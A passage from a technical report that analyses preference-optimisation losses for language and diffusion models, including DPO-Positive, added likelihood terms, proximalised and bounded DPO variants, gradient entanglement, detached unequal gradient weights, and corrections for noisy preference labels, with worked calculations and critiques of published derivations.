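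A simpler remedy is to add $-\gamma\log\pi(y_w)$ to the loss, which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, weighted by $\gamma$. Contrastive Preference Optimization, a method for machine translation, combines this term with a version of DPO that has no reference model. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) calls dropping the reference model an ad-hoc change that saves computation.

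Yan and colleagues justify the likelihood term by its gradient, which stays at full strength as DPO's gradient on the chosen response shrinks. Their printed loss has the wrong sign on this term, but the gradient they derive from it is correct. Razin and colleagues extend their analysis to such losses and show formally how the term counteracts displacement. Both arguments concern training dynamics, the fourth kind of justification, and neither explains why the policy that minimises the loss should be good. Unlike the penalty in DPO-Positive, the likelihood term is always active, so in the opening example it keeps pushing C's probability towards zero however good C is.

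### A likelihood term from an adversarial reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, observe that earlier methods used such terms without a theory of why they help. Their own derivation begins with uncertainty about the reward. A small dataset is consistent with many reward functions, and a policy that trusts one of them may favour responses that the data barely cover. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward that still fits the labels:

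$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)-r(y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+L_D(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ is drawn from the policy and $y_0$ from a fixed baseline distribution, $L_D(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward $r$ on the data, and $\eta$ is the weight that the adversary's objective gives to lowering the policy's score.

Suppose that one can swap the maximum and the minimum. Maximising over $\pi$ for a fixed reward is then the KL-regularised problem behind DPO, and its best value is $\beta\log Z$. This leaves $\beta\log Z-r(y_0)$, which equals $-\beta\log\big(\pi(y_0)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_0)\big)$ by DPO's formula for the reward. The reference model is fixed, so its part has no effect on the minimum. The loss becomes

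$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y_0)\big].$$

If the baseline distribution consists of the chosen responses, this is DPO plus a likelihood term. Liu and colleagues call it Regularized Preference Optimization. They also prove that a policy trained on $N$ pairs falls short of any policy the data cover well, in true reward, by at most an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

The results need several assumptions:

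- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward belongs to the class of rewards under consideration and lies between 0 and $R$.
- The data cover the policy that serves as the comparison.
- The reward class is compact, and the objective has a convexity property in the reward. This is what allows the swap.
- The policy can be any distribution over responses to which the reference model gives some probability.
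- $\eta$ and $\beta$ take prescribed values, including $\beta=1/\sqrt N$.

A network of fixed size generally doesn't meet the convexity or policy conditions. With 60,000 pairs, the prescribed $\beta$ is about 0.004, far below the usual 0.1. The bound also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is over 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5. So the theory gives a good reason for the form of the term, but little guidance on how strong to make it.

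Liu and colleagues set $\eta=0.005$ after comparing values on held-out data. By the printed formula, the likelihood term's push on the chosen response starts at 1% of DPO's and exceeds it only when $\beta m$ passes about 5.3. The chosen responses still kept a noticeably higher probability than under DPO. For two starting models, the resulting models beat DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is about 4 points and neither is clearly above 50%. On AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rates rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other.

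### Restoring the missing part of DPO's regulariser

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to the DPO loss itself. Let $v=\beta m$, and let $p$ be the share of labels that favour the first response. Since $\log\sigma(v)-\log\sigma(-v)=v$, DPO's average loss on a pair splits into two parts:

$$-p\log\sigma(v)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-v)=-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)v+\log\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac v2\big).$$

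Only the part containing $p$ depends on the labels. The other part is a regulariser, which is lowest when $v=0$. Averaged over every possible pair of responses, it would be lowest only when the policy equals the reference model. DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it constrains the difference between two log-ratios but lets both rise or fall by the same amount. Guo and colleagues call this "likelihood underdetermination".

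The regulariser needs no labels, so one can extend it to unlabelled responses. There are too many of these to list, so Guo and colleagues group them into a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones. They prove that the resulting loss has a minimum if the regulariser is strong enough. At that minimum, the probabilities of all unlabelled responses together change by a common factor. Responses that win more than average have their probabilities multiplied by a larger factor, and those that lose more than average by a smaller one.

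For preference pairs, one version amounts to DPO with invented ties between each labelled response and the hyper response. In the opening example, with $\beta=1$ and half the sampling weight on A and B, the loss is lowest at about (0.61, 0.21, 0.18). The margin stays finite even though every label agrees, and C keeps most of its probability.

The loss becomes simpler for a real language model because any particular response has a tiny probability (about $e^{-42}$ for the right answer in the blue-sky example). The hyper response therefore has a probability of almost exactly 1 both before and after training, so its log-ratio is practically zero and the invented ties pull $s_w$ and $s_l$ separately towards zero. With $\beta=0.1$ and the same sampling weight, the loss is lowest when the right answer's log-probability is −36.7, up from −42, and the wrong answer's is −43.3, down from −38. The method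 therefore determines each response's probability, which DPO does not, and unlike DPO-Positive it also limits how far the chosen response can rise.

The decomposition is exact, and the regulariser follows from it. But the ties are assumed for convenience, since nobody would judge a good answer as likely to lose as to win against whatever else a model could write.

Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Under DPO, responses became much longer and the win rate fell during training, while both stayed roughly steady under the new loss. With a Mistral model, the new loss scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 18.4%, and 6.06 on MT-Bench against 5.52, but slightly lower than DPO on ARC, a test of science questions. These are each method's best results over several values of $\beta$. The comparison leaves out DPO-Positive and added likelihood terms,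 so it doesn't test whether the derived regulariser works better than these simpler ones.

### Penalising what the reference model would have said

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, takes a different approach and penalises a third response. This is the reference model's greedy response, which the model produces by always picking its most probable next token. The penalty applies only while the trained model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and it grows with the gap between their log-probabilities. (Sun abbreviates the method to DPOP, which other papers use for DPO-Positive.)

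With Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 46.4%, against 44.0% for SimPO and 41.8% for DPO. With Gemma-2-9B, it was 78.2%, against 74.9% for the best alternative. But Sun ranked the settings on the same benchmark, and the fifth-best setting for Llama scored 43.5%, below SimPO. The form of the penalty also mattered, since one of the three forms did slightly worse than DPO with no penalty. The workshop paper gives an intuition for the method but no derivation, and acknowledges that some greedy responses may deserve to be kept.

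The method also doesn't address likelihood displacement directly. In the C-heavy policy, A is still more likely than B, so the penalty doesn't apply. The table shows the extra loss each approach adds for the two policies in the opening example, leaving out adjustable weights.

| Addition to the loss | A-heavy policy | C-heavy policy | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,-s_w)$, as in DPO-Positive | 0 | 2.08 | an analysis of the failure, plus results; no derivation of the penalty |
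| $-\log\pi(y_w)$ | 0.02 | 3.00 | in use first, derived later by Liu and colleagues |
| Ties with the hyper response ($\beta=0.1$, half weight) | 0.01 | 0.05 | derived from DPO's own loss |
| Gated penalty on the greedy response | 0 | 0 | results alone |

Liu and colleagues' derivation doesn't extend to DPO-Positive, because it produces a term that always favours raising the chosen response's probability, whereas DPO-Positive's penalty is zero once that probability reaches its value under the reference model.

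### When a fall is harmless

All of this assumes that the chosen response should not become less likely, which isn't always true. In the toy table that introduced DPO, for example, the optimal policy makes B slightly less likely even though B beats C, so penalising that drop would move the model away from the optimum.

For pairs that the reference model wrote itself, some loss of probability is unavoidable. If both responses in each pair are samples from the reference model, then over many pairs

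$$\mathbb{E}[s_w+s_l]=-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is negative as soon as the model changes at all. The chosen responses can still gain on average, but only if the average margin is more than twice the KL divergence.

Data from Yan and colleagues fit this. They trained two Baichuan2 models on maths problems with four kinds of pairs. The chosen responses became less likely only when both responses came from the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model, and those pairs gave the best results. They raised the 13-billion-parameter model's share of top marks from 32.2% to 37.1%. The other three kinds gave between 26.8% and 32.9%, even though their chosen responses became more likely. The pairs also differed in other ways, so the results don't show that the fall helped, but they do show that a model can improve while its chosen responses become less likely.

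Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to "yes" and other spellings of the same word. If both responses in a pair lose probability, responses outside the data must gain it, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, but those responses need not be worse.

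The refusal experiment also used pairs the models had written themselves, so some fall in average log-probability was inevitable. The harm came from the responses that became more likely, and a developer can identify those only by sampling responses from the trained model and reading them.

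## Detached and unequal gradients

A penalty protects the chosen response by adding a term to the loss. LPO also detaches gradients so that it can give unequal weights to the chosen and rejected responses. The usual argument for this kind of control is that DPO's gradient on the rejected response is much larger than its gradient on the chosen one.

### Does the rejected response dominate?

*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* makes the argument in terms of probability ratios. Write $x_1=e^{s_w}$ and $x_2=e^{s_l}$ for the trained model's probability over the reference model's. The DPO loss becomes $-\log\frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta+x_2^\beta}$, and its slopes are

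$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{x_1},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{x_2}.$$

The gradient for the chosen response is $x_2/x_1$ times the size of the gradient for the rejected one. This ratio is below 1 when the margin is positive, so the paper concludes that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones.

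The algebra is right but the conclusion doesn't follow, because training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$, not the ratios themselves. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta x_2=x_2\,\nabla_\theta s_l$, so a small $x_2$ makes the loss steeper in $x_2$ but also makes $x_2$ less sensitive to changes in $\theta$, and the two effects cancel. With respect to the log-ratios, the slopes of the loss are $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which are equal and opposite at every margin $m$.

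Once training has moved the blue-sky pair to $s_w=2$ and $s_l=-3$, the slopes with respect to the ratios are −0.005 and 0.76, so the rejected response appears to dominate by a factor of 148. The slopes with respect to the log-ratios are −0.038 and 0.038. If the two log-ratios could move independently, a small step would change the chosen response's ratio 148 times as much as the rejected one's, the opposite of the claim.

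Wang and colleagues repeat the argument in the LPO paper and add another mistake. They define $x_1$ and $x_2$ as log-ratios but keep the formulas for ratios. With $x_2=-3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the term $x_2^\beta$ in those formulas becomes $(-3)^{0.1}$, which isn't a real number, and the formulas give the ratio of the two slopes' sizes as −1.5 instead of 1. The paper also presents a constant slope ratio as an advantage of LPO, although DPO's slope ratio is already constant.

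Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, repeat the argument in another form. They write the rejected response's gradient as $\nabla_\theta\pi(y_l)/\pi(y_l)$ and warn that it becomes extremely large as $\pi(y_l)$ approaches zero. But the numerator shrinks too. For a single token, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits has a norm of at most $\sqrt2$, however improbable the token.

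Rejected responses can still cause problems, but explaining these problems requires the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the shared parameters, which the slopes do not include.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work with those gradients directly. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. If a method pushes the chosen response up with weight $a$ and the rejected one down with weight $b$, then a small step of size $\eta$ gives approximately

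$$\Delta s_w=\eta\big(a\lVert g_w\rVert^2-b\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta s_l=\eta\big(a\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-b\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

The change in each response's probability depends on the other response's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The chosen response becomes more likely only if $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\frac ab\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and the rejected one becomes less likely only if $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\frac ba\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. In DPO, $a=b$, so both responses lose probability if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is longer. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient is often longer in practice, so the original worry is partly right.

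The table shows what unequal weights can and can't do by applying the formulas to made-up gradients with lengths 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.2.

| Weights $a$, $b$ | $\Delta s_w/\eta$ | $\Delta s_l/\eta$ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (as in DPO) | −0.20 | −2.80 | +2.60 |
| 1, 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.80 | +1.20 |
| 1, 0.04 (LPO's ratio for maths) | +0.95 | +1.04 | −0.09 |
| 1, 4 (LPO's ratio for general tasks) | −3.80 | −14.80 | +11.00 |

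To first order, the margin can't shrink with equal weights, because its change is $\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$ times a positive number. With unequal weights, it can. In the third row, the term meant to raise the chosen response's log-probability raises the rejected response's even more, and the margin falls.

The second row divides each gradient by its own length, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. Both conditions then reduce to $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\lVert g_w\rVert\lVert g_l\rVert$, which always holds, so a small enough step never lowers the chosen response's probability or raises the rejected one's. Yuan and colleagues outline this rule as a possible design and give no benchmark results for it.

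Their evidence for entanglement comes partly from training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Adding a term for the chosen response to the loss raises $a$, and under losses with such a term the chosen response's probability rose, as the conditions predict.

Yuan and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short texts. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen one became less likely. With longer shared endings, the gradients were more similar and the chosen response's probability fell further. But it fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise. The researchers suggest that the first-order approximation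 may be too loose. The experiment therefore supports the general link between similar gradients and falling probabilities, but the exact condition did not predict the result.

Their proof for one-token responses is also narrow. It assumes that training changes only the network's last layer, in which case the chosen token always gains probability. In Razin and colleagues' "No" and "Never" experiment, training could change the rest of the network too, and the chosen token lost most of its probability.

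### The learning-dynamics account

Ren and Sutherland's explanation concerns where the lost probability goes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the formula behind it. After one training step on a prompt $x$, the log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal A(x')\,\mathcal K(x',x)\,\mathcal G(x,y).$$

From right to left, $\mathcal G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example, $\mathcal K$ measures how strongly a change in one prompt's logits carries over to the other's, and $\mathcal A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

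For a step that lowers the probability of one token, the logits move by $-\eta(e_l-\pi)$, where $e_l$ is 1 for the penalised token and 0 for the rest. The penalised token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability. The effect depends on how likely the penalised token was to begin with. Here is one step with $\eta=1$ on a made-up distribution over four tokens:

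| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After penalising A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| After penalising D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

Penalising the likely token A spreads its probability over the other tokens. Penalising the unlikely token D instead makes A even more dominant, and B and C lose probability even though the data doesn't penalise them. Ren and Sutherland call this second case the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) states that in DPO the effect requires the rejected response to be an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns low probability.

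DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and this can cancel the effect. For two one-token responses to the same prompt, weights $a$ and $b$ move the logits in the direction

$$a(e_w-\pi)-b(e_l-\pi)=a\,e_w-b\,e_l+(b-a)\,\pi.$$

With equal weights, the last term vanishes. If $b$ is larger, as in LPO's setting for general tasks, the term favours tokens that are already likely. In longer responses, though, the model predicts later tokens from different preceding text, so the two $\pi$ terms differ and equal weights no longer cancel them exactly.

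*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the pattern in Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained with DPO on dialogue. Log-probability fell by 11.9 for chosen responses and 26.4 for rejected ones, but rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely response. Squeezing predicts these changes, although entanglement could also explain why both chosen and rejected responses became less likely.

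One step may be a poor guide to a whole training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured, at earlier checkpoints of a DPO training run, whether the push towards chosen responses and the push away from rejected ones were each moving the model towards the responses it gave at the end of training. On new prompts from the training distribution, most of the movement towards the final responses came from the push towards chosen responses, and the push away from rejected ones had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the push away from rejected responses moved the model away from its final responses early in training and towards them later. So the squeezing account describes a single step correctly, but it doesn't establish that rejected responses determine what a DPO-trained model ends up writing.

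### What detaching does to the objective

A detached term keeps its value in the loss but counts as a constant in the gradient. In the first half of LPO's loss, $\lvert\bar s_w-\mathrm{sg}(\bar s_l)-c\rvert$, the rejected response's log-ratio still affects whether the margin has reached the target $c$ but receives no gradient.

Detaching doesn't change the objective if both halves have the same weight, because their gradients then add up to the gradient of the original absolute loss. The following calculation, which doesn't come from the papers, shows how unequal weights change the objective.

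Suppose that the method pushes $s_w$ up with weight $a$ and $s_l$ down with weight $b$ while the margin is below $c$, and reverses both pushes above it. A loss with these slopes would have to be

$$-a\,s_w+b\,s_l+C_1\ \text{ below the target},\qquad a\,s_w-b\,s_l+C_2\ \text{ above it}.$$

For the loss to be continuous, the two expressions must agree wherever $s_w-s_l=c$. Substituting $s_l=s_w-c$ turns the first into $(b-a)s_w$ plus a constant and the second into $(a-b)s_w$ plus a constant. These agree along the whole line only if $a=b$, so with unequal weights, no continuous loss that depends on the two log-ratios has this update as its gradient. The same holds for smooth curves, because the slopes would give unequal mixed second derivatives.

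LPO's penalty can't fix this, since it depends only on $\bar s_w$ and already has a loss of its own. The results on properness and the error bound of Agarwal and colleagues describe policies at or near the minimum of a loss, so they can't be used to determine where this update ends up.

For an isolated pair, the damage is small. The pushes still reverse at $m=c$, so the stopping condition is the one that the original loss had. Only the point on that line changes. If the two log-ratios start at zero and move independently, they travel in the ratio $a$ to $-b$ and stop at $s_w=\frac{ac}{a+b}$ and $s_l=-\frac{bc}{a+b}$. With $c=2.5$:

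| Weights $a$, $b$ | $s_w$ at the end | $s_l$ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| 1, 0.04 | 2.40 | −0.10 |
| 1, 4 | 0.50 | −2.00 |

All three end points minimise the absolute loss for this pair, so one could say that the weights merely choose between equally good solutions.

That defence fails once labels disagree. Let a fraction $p$ of labels favour A over B, let $m$ be A's margin over B, and let $w(m)$ be the size of the slope at that margin, which for DPO's curve is $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. Each response now gets the chosen weight for some labels and the rejected weight for the others. Averaged over labels, the margin moves at a rate of

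$$(a+b)\,\big[p\,w(m)-(1-p)\,w(-m)\big],$$

and the sum of the two log-ratios moves at a rate of

$$(a-b)\,\big[p\,w(m)+(1-p)\,w(-m)\big].$$

The first is zero at the margin that minimises the original loss, so the margin settles in the right place. On DPO's curve, the second is zero only if $a=b$. Both log-ratios keep falling without limit if the rejected weight is larger, and keep rising until A and B hold all the probability if the chosen weight is larger. LPO's penalty sets a lower limit, so it has to counteract a drift that the unequal weights create.

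In a real network the log-ratios aren't independent. A step on one pair changes the log-ratios of others, and entangled gradients can even shrink the margin. The log-ratios are also limited because probabilities can't exceed 1. The right answer in the blue-sky example has a reference log-probability of −42 over 20 tokens, so its average log-ratio can't exceed 2.1, and the 2.40 in the table is impossible. The end points show which way the weights push the log-ratios, but not where a language model will stop.

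A loss can push the two responses unequally without detaching gradients. For example, $-\log\sigma(\beta^+s_w-\beta^-s_l)$ pushes them in a fixed ratio and is an ordinary function that one can minimise. Yan and colleagues tested a loss of this form, called Flex-DPO. With $\beta^+=0.1$ and $\beta^-=0.08$, it improved on DPO by 0.1 to 1.0 points across four maths results. But the normaliser $Z(x)$ from DPO's derivation cancels only if the two coefficients are equal, so Flex-DPO no longer has DPO's link to the KL-regularised goal.

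### A precedent from reinforcement learning

An update can be sound without being the gradient of a loss. Temporal-difference learning is a standard way to estimate the future reward from each situation. It moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next situation, and treats that target as a constant, as detaching does. In 1997 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the method converges for linear models if the data come from the policy under evaluation.

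It can diverge on other data. Suppose a model with one parameter $w$ values one state at $w$ and the next at $2w$, and no reward ever arrives, so the correct value of $w$ is 0. If training uses only the step from the first state to the second, with future rewards discounted by $\gamma$, each update adds $\alpha(2\gamma-1)w$ to $w$, where $\alpha>0$ is the step size. For any $\gamma$ above one half, a nonzero $w$ grows in magnitude without limit. Gradient descent on the squared error without detaching the target would bring $w$ to zero if the steps were small enough.

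LPO's update has no convergence proof of this kind. Offline preference data also resemble the harder case, because they rarely come from the model being trained.

### Easing off improbable responses, with and without a loss

Both the entanglement and squeezing accounts suggest pushing less hard on a rejected response once it has become improbable. One way is to build the reduction into the loss. *Rethinking DPO* introduces Bounded-DPO, which replaces the trained model's probability of the rejected response with a mixture of $\lambda$ parts trained model and $1-\lambda$ parts reference model. In log-ratios, the loss is

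$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[s_w-\log(\lambda e^{s_l}+1-\lambda)\big]\Big).$$

However far $s_l$ falls, it can contribute at most $-\log(1-\lambda)$ to the bracket, which is 0.69 for $\lambda=0.5$. Any further increase has to come from the chosen response. So if training starts at the reference model and the loss on the pair never rises, then $\pi(y_w)\ge(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$. This holds because the bracket starts at zero and can't become negative, so $s_w$ can't fall below $\log(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability. In practice, training on other pairs can raise the loss on this one, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

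The paper also proves that, for a dataset with a single pair, the loss is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1. It presents this as an advantage over DPO, whose loss can approach its minimum with the chosen response at almost any probability. But this also means that every response outside the pair has a probability of 0 at the minimum. Even if the labels disagree about which response is better, multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss. So Bounded-DPO has a well-defined minimum, but it no longer balances reward against staying near the reference model.

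The paper compares Bounded-DPO with DPO, DPO-Positive and an added likelihood term in a toy task with four prompts and four responses to each. Half of the responses never appear in the preference pairs. The paper reports that rejected responses heavily influence both DPO and DPO-Positive, which can shift probability to the unseen responses. It also reports that Bounded-DPO performs better than existing losses on real models.

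Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, gets a similar reduction by detaching. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[s_w-g\,s_l]\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{sg}\big(\sigma(\alpha(q-\tau))\big).$$

In one version, $q$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, with $\tau=0.10$ and $\alpha=50$. In the other, it is the 10th percentile of those probabilities.

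For the blue-sky pair, the wrong answer has 15 tokens and a log-probability of −41 after some training, so $q=0.065$ and the gate is at 0.15. The gate reduces the push on the wrong answer from DPO's 0.038 to 0.0065. It also raises the push on the right answer from 0.038 to 0.044, because the gated margin is smaller and the logistic curve flattens later. Mouiche and Bahi point out both effects.

They trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 dialogue pairs and measured how log-probabilities changed from the starting model:

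| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The gate clearly prevents the collapse that occurs with DPO. But IPO also prevents most of it, and Cal-DPO, which pulls the implied rewards towards fixed targets, does almost as well as the gate on chosen responses. Mouiche and Bahi report that judges preferred the gated models' responses across 32 comparisons. The gate's effect depends on the threshold, though. When they combined the gate with an extended fine-tuning stage and used $\tau=0.03$, the gate barely activated on this model and the chosen responses lost 5.42.

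Gate-DPO's update isn't the gradient of a loss wherever the gate is changing, because $g$ depends on $s_l$ and the detached formula omits that dependence. This seems avoidable in the geometric-mean version by replacing $g\,s_l$ with a function $\Gamma(s_l)$ whose slope is $g$. An ordinary loss would then produce the same relative push at each point. Bounded-DPO already has this form. Its term $\log(\lambda e^{s_l}+1-\lambda)$ has slope $\sigma\big(s_l+\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big)$, which is also a logistic gate that closes as the rejected response becomes less likely. InfoPO's loss is $-s_w+e^{s_l}$ up to a constant, so its push on the rejected response shrinks in proportion to that response's probability, without detaching.

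### Weights derived from a guarantee

The methods so far choose the weights first and then examine the effect. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the desired effect and solves for the weight. It does this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image in a preference pair has a loss that measures the model's error in predicting its noise. Under the usual adaptation of DPO, the gap between the two losses widened as intended, but both losses rose and the generated images got worse.

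Fu and colleagues require that a small step never increase the preferred image's loss $L^w$. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the other image's gradient, this gives

$$\lambda\le\frac{\lVert\nabla L^w\rVert^2}{\langle\nabla L^w,\nabla L^l\rangle}$$

whenever the inner product is positive, and no limit otherwise. It is the entanglement condition for the chosen response, solved for the weight. With the made-up gradients used earlier, the limit is $1/1.2\approx0.83$, compared with DPO's 1. They apply it by replacing $L^l$ with $\mathrm{sg}(L^l)+\lambda\big(L^l-\mathrm{sg}(L^l)\big)$, which leaves the value of the loss alone and multiplies its gradient by $\lambda$.

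The guarantee covers only one small step on one pair, and the practical method doesn't fully preserve even that. Computing the limit from parameter gradients takes a lot of computation, so Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the model's output instead, and multiply the limit by $1-\mu$ to allow for the error. They set $\mu$ at 0.9, 0.2 or 0.6 depending on the model and the base method. At 0.9, the formula allows only a tenth of the estimated limit, so the result depends heavily on tuning, although the derivation was supposed to determine it.

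The table shows the time per training step and two automatic scores, PickScore and HPS, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model. Both scores predict which images people would prefer.

| Method | PickScore | HPS | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for diffusion | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 183 |
| with a fixed smaller weight | 0.2158 | 0.2803 | 183 |
| with the practical limit | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 184 |
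| with the limit from parameter gradients | 0.2176 | 0.2828 | 314 |

The approximation scores almost the same as the exact version, so it seems to lose little. But a fixed smaller weight, which has no guarantee, achieves about two thirds of the improvement. Fine-tuning on the preferred images alone also scored 0.2168 and 0.2838, so on this model most of the benefit may come from giving the rejected images less weight. On the larger SDXL model, fine-tuning alone lowered both scores while the safeguarded method raised them slightly, which is better evidence that the rejected images contribute something.

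*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also gives a guarantee, for a loss that multiplies each log-ratio by the response's probability relative to a recent snapshot of the model. The loss clips each multiplier separately to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. According to the theorem, any policy within this range can score below the snapshot on the paper's objective by at most a small amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. As printed, the theorem can't be right, because clipping limits the size of a step without ensuring that it goes in the right direction. For example, when the snapshot is the reference model, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the range includes a policy that makes the chosen response 20% less likely and the rejected one 20% more likely. This policy lowers the objective from −0.693 to −0.713, a fall of about 0.02, whereas the theorem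 allows at most 0.0001.

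## Wrong labels: what theory says about noisy preferences

Annotators make mistakes, so 80% of labels can favour a response without 80% of people preferring it. The analysis so far has treated the two percentages as equal. Papers on noisy preferences use "noise" for at least three different things, and a correction designed for one can do damage when the data contain another.

Random reversals are the simplest case. An annotator clicks the wrong button with the same probability $\varepsilon$ on every pair, whatever the responses contain.

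When people disagree 80 to 20 about which response is better, a label for the less popular one correctly records one person's opinion, but some papers count it as noise. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) and *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) both study "uncertain" labels, which favour A over B with probability $\sigma(\alpha(r_A-r_B))$. At $\alpha=1$ this is the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO's derivation already assumes. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$, DPO's optimal margins are half as large, and halving $\beta$ restores them.

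Errors can also depend on the pair. Annotators may slip more often when both responses are long or nearly equal in quality, or they may favour one model's output however good it is. (A dataset can also contain poor responses with correct labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) calls a version of this "pointwise noise", and LPO's test on lower-quality data was of this kind.)

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives noise estimates for public datasets ranging from minor to nearly 50%. If half the labels were reversed at random, they would carry no information, so the highest estimates probably include a good deal of disagreement.

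### A 90% majority with a fifth of the labels reversed

Suppose 90% of people prefer response A, and annotators reverse 20% of labels at random. The share of labels that favour A falls to

$$\tilde p=0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74.$$

The table repeats the earlier calculation of best margins with this share, again with $\beta=0.2$ and target $c=2.5$. The numbers were calculated for this report and don't come from the papers.

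| Loss | Best margin, correct labels | Best margin, 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 10.99 | 5.23 |
| Squared (IPO) | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Absolute (LPO's first term) | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Random label reversals have the simplest effect on the squared loss. Because $2\tilde p-1=(1-2\varepsilon)(2p-1)$, they shrink every best margin by the same factor, here 0.6. Raising the target from $c$ to $c/(1-2\varepsilon)$, here 4.17, restores the original margins exactly.

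The logistic margins shrink unevenly. A nearly even pair keeps about 60% of its margin, but the margin for a pair with a 99% majority drops from 22.98 to 6.75. The labels also stop following Bradley-Terry. In the earlier example with majorities of 90%, 60% and 93%, the best margins become 5.23 for A over B, 1.21 for B over C and 5.71 for A over C. A policy's margin for A over C must equal the sum of the other two, which is 6.44 here, so no policy can have the best margin on all three pairs.

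The absolute loss's best margin doesn't change, because it depends only on which response the majority prefers, and random reversals at a rate below 50% don't change which one that is. With unlimited data and a separate fit for each pair, all three losses would still rank every pair correctly.

### Two corrections that need the noise rate

Write $v=\beta m$ and $\ell(v)=\log(1+e^{-v})$ for DPO's loss. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

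$$L_{\mathrm{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(v)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-v).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale:

$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(v)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-v)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

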